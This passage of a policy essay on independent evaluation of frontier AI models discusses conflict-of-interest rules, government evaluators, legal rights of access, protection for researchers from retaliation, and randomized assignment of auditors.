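The strictest conflict-of-interest rules would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models, which is a common objection to strict rules in general. If an evaluator has ten technical staff, including three who have worked at OpenAI and three who have worked at Anthropic, a rule against ever employing former lab staff would exclude all six. A rule that barred people from assessing their former employer for a year after they leave might exclude one or two from each assessment, and they could assess the other company in the meantime.

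Shares are easier to deal with, because an evaluator can usually sell them without losing expertise. Some former employees of AI companies have to wait before they can sell. Until then, they should stay off assessments of their old company and probably of its closest rivals, since bad news about a rival could raise the value of their shares.

When only people with conflicts have the right knowledge, they can explain how a system works while others decide whether it is safe. The American heart associations similarly let conflicted experts discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. A shortage of experts without conflicts is therefore a good argument for rules that apply to particular tasks and for training more evaluators, but a weak one for relying on disclosure alone.

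#### State evaluators and a right of access

A government could also employ the evaluators itself. Companies couldn't dismiss them, and a legislature could give them powers that a nonprofit wouldn't get. But like the staff of the existing AI safety institutes, they might have career ties to the companies and face political pressure. A government that uses both its own evaluators and independent ones is less likely to miss something because of one group's bias.

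A legal right of access would help every kind of evaluator. Without it, a company could still withhold documents that an assigned evaluator with guaranteed funding needed. The right should cover unreleased models, incident records and private interviews with staff, with strict rules to protect trade secrets. It should belong to whoever the regulator appoints, so that a company couldn't end it after a critical report.

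Researchers who have no agreement with a company need a simple assurance that it won't sue them for testing its products. At a 2024 workshop described on Princeton's Freedom to Tinker blog, Deb Raji, who studies AI audits, said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger, a specialist in computer security law, added that legal protections for security research needed to cover research on other problems, such as bias and harmful outputs. Such protection would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to decide which researchers are qualified.

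The remedies work best together, as the parts of the Gujarat experiment probably did. A regulator could appoint at least one evaluator for each new frontier model, pay the evaluator from a compulsory levy, guarantee it access to the model and have a second team repeat some of its tests. The company could still invite other evaluators.

There are too few frontier companies to test such a scheme the way Duflo and colleagues tested theirs. But California's definition of an AI audit also covers far more ordinary systems. If the state eventually requires audits of, say, hiring software, hundreds of companies might need one. The state could assign auditors to a random half of those companies, let the others choose their own, and re-check a sample of audits from both groups.
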